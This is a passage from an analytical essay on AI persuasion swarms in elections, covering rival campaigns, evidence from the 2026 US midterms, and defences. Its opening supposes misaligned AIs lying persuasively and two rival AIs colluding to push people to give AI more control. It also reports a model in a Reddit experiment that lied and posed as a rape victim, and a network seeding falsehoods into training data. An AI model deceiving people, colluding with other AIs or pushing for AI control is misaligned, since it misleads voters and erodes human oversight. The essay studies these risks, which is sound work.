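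*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also casts doubt on whether a second AI would solve the problem. Having two AIs argue against each other would protect people only as well as debate between AIs works in general, which is uncertain. The second AI might not be able to catch the first one's lies, and the first could meanwhile influence a person's close allies and much of the information that person sees.

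Two rival AI systems could also support opposing parties but agree on the most important issue, with both encouraging people to give AI more control. Competition between them would then offer no protection. Linch now thinks AI is somewhat less likely to reach this level of persuasion before it can fully automate AI research, so other dangers from AI may come first.

### What a balance between rivals requires

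Two campaigns can offset each other's effect on average opinion without being identical. A campaign's effect is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of people it reaches, how far it moves each of them, and how much of that movement remains when they decide. Small advantages therefore compound, so a campaign that is 20% better than its rival on all three has a 73% larger effect.

Having similar models is probably the easiest condition to meet. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best models that companies offer only through their own services. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a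 different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

A campaign that relies on open-weight models, perhaps to avoid a company's safeguards, therefore gives up about three months of progress. It may lose little persuasive power, because these indices measure general ability. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarizes evidence that training a model to persuade matters more than making it bigger. An operator who has downloaded a model can train it that way. Private models could create a larger imbalance. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with such models, so a campaign with a developer's help could have a lead that outsiders can't measure.

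Campaigns with equally capable models can still differ in reach. A model can write a million posts, but the number of people who read them depends on followers, advertising, the platform's ranking system and whether the platform removes the accounts. In Africa, for example, the Russian network had far more followers than the French one despite having fewer Facebook accounts.

Equal budgets help competing campaigns cancel out only if both sides spend them equally well. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign that spent $1 million using AI would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters, while a rival that spent the same amount on traditional methods would persuade 10,000. The advantage is modest because AI makes writing almost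 free but does little to lower the cost of reaching people.

A message can appear too late for a rival to answer it before some people vote. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia. Even a perfect rebuttal the next day would have been too late for anyone who had already voted.

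### When one company supplies or filters both sides

If two campaigns rent the same model, they have equal tools only while the company that provides it treats them equally. The company could refuse one side's requests, close that side's accounts or give the other side a newer model. Even an impartial company would limit what both campaigns could say with the model, so competition between them wouldn't bring out arguments that the company blocks.

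A company can also influence a contest through the chatbot that voters use to check what they have heard. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Talarico video, which gave the accusation more credibility than a social media post could have. A rival campaign can't easily correct such errors, because voters check its messages with the same tools. If a chatbot repeated 90% of one side's claims and 45% of the other's, the second side would have to make twice as many claims, perhaps without ever knowing why, to get equal coverage.

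Some campaigns already seem to write for AI systems. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The sites appear to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training data for language models. A rival could publish its own fabricated articles, but models would then learn from two sets of falsehoods.

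### The missing evidence of large effects

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, though a late swing caused by AI adverts should have helped Republicans.

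Cancellation doesn't explain the lack of a visible effect, because one side did nearly all the spending. But the result doesn't show that the adverts had no effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them, and a polling error of four points could easily hide an effect of one point. Also, most of the experiments that worried people tested conversations with chatbots, not adverts.

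Tadepalli's figures on conversations are more informative. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved about 13 points, as far as people did in the best experiments, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been only 0.2 points.

This supports Simon's view that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla draw a similar conclusion from their eight-week experiment. Chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so studies that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the political risk.

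The record of foreign campaigns also supports the sceptics. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on covert operations using its models covered five campaigns, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. But that report is from 2024 and could include only campaigns that OpenAI had caught. Successful campaigns might be harder to catch, though we can't infer from this that any exist.

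Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, offers the partial reply that experiments can also understate what AI can do. OpenAI's contractors rated arguments by its model GPT-4o as better than about 78% of comparable human arguments. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran the same model on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, it seems to have outperformed about 98% of users at changing people's minds. Its accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Research ethics rules normally forbid such deception, but they won't stop a dishonest campaign. However, people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the model didn't have to win their attention.

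Another reply is that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Linch thinks this is less impressive than it sounds, because the donations were fractions of a pound.

Linch takes a position between the two camps and judges that AI is currently somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at real-world persuasion. One reason is that people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use AI no more than other office workers. If AI were clearly better at their work, they would probably have adopted it as quickly as programmers have.

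So far, the sceptics have the better case about large shifts in political opinion, but their evidence is less informative about some other harms. Tadepalli deliberately excludes the case of an AI manipulating a platform's recommendations. Harassment only has to reach its target, and articles written to enter a model's training data don't need human readers.

### Counter-campaigns and other defences

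A counter-campaign answers a swarm's messages, while other defences try to reduce their number or reveal where they come from. The best evidence that answering works is an experiment in which a second chatbot more than reversed the effect of one that had promoted a conspiracy theory, though the design favoured the correction. But Costello and colleagues also found that people rated the chatbot promoting the theory as more informative and collaborative than one that debunked it, and that talking to the promoting chatbot left them with more trust in AI. An honest campaign therefore can't count on people preferring it to a dishonest one.

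Schroeder and colleagues would allow defensive AI agents to post counter-messages, but call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure". A government could use such agents to suppress dissent or win elections. The proposal therefore requires independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation and a clear label on every message. The agents should act only where investigators have verified a campaign, because flooding a platform with replies would drown out the people they are meant to protect. These limits would make a counter-campaign more like a public warning service than a rival swarm.

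Detection has the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide which side is right, because detectors look for coordination among accounts, regardless of what they post. Operators can respond by making their swarms imitate grassroots movements, and detectors may then misclassify real activists as bots.

Detection also has to work equally well against both campaigns. In the example with 1,000 real posts, removing 90% of each campaign's fake posts would put apparent support at 57%, close to the true 60%. Removing 90% of only the supporting campaign's fake posts would put it at 25%, much further from the true figure than the 52% readers would see if the platform did nothing.

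*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US federal government was working less closely with states and technology companies before the midterms. Detection depends on this cooperation, because a state official who sees only local posts, or a company that sees only its own platform, may miss one of the competing campaigns.

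Disclosure leaves suspicious posts online but warns people about them. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. They also want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic. Labels could weaken a false consensus without silencing anyone. But a swarm could falsely report its opponents to get them labelled, and frequent warnings might make people distrust genuine posts too.

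Limits on fake accounts reduce the swarm's main advantage over a single persuasive writer, which is its ability to look like a crowd. Platforms could charge a small fee or verify that each account belongs to a person while letting that person post anonymously. But millions of people lack identity documents, dissidents may not trust a promise of anonymity, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Even so, making each account more expensive would shrink both sides' swarms, whereas a counter-swarm would add more fake accounts.

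Governments and platforms could also act against businesses that sell fake engagement and covert campaigns, and stop paying for content that swarms have spread. These measures too would be even-handed if they covered political parties and their contractors as well as foreign states.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may resist rules that restrict their own campaigns. Competition strengthens that resistance because a party that gives up its AI swarm while its opponent keeps one risks losing influence. A rule that binds both parties removes that risk, and if their campaigns were mostly offsetting each other, neither would lose much influence by obeying it.
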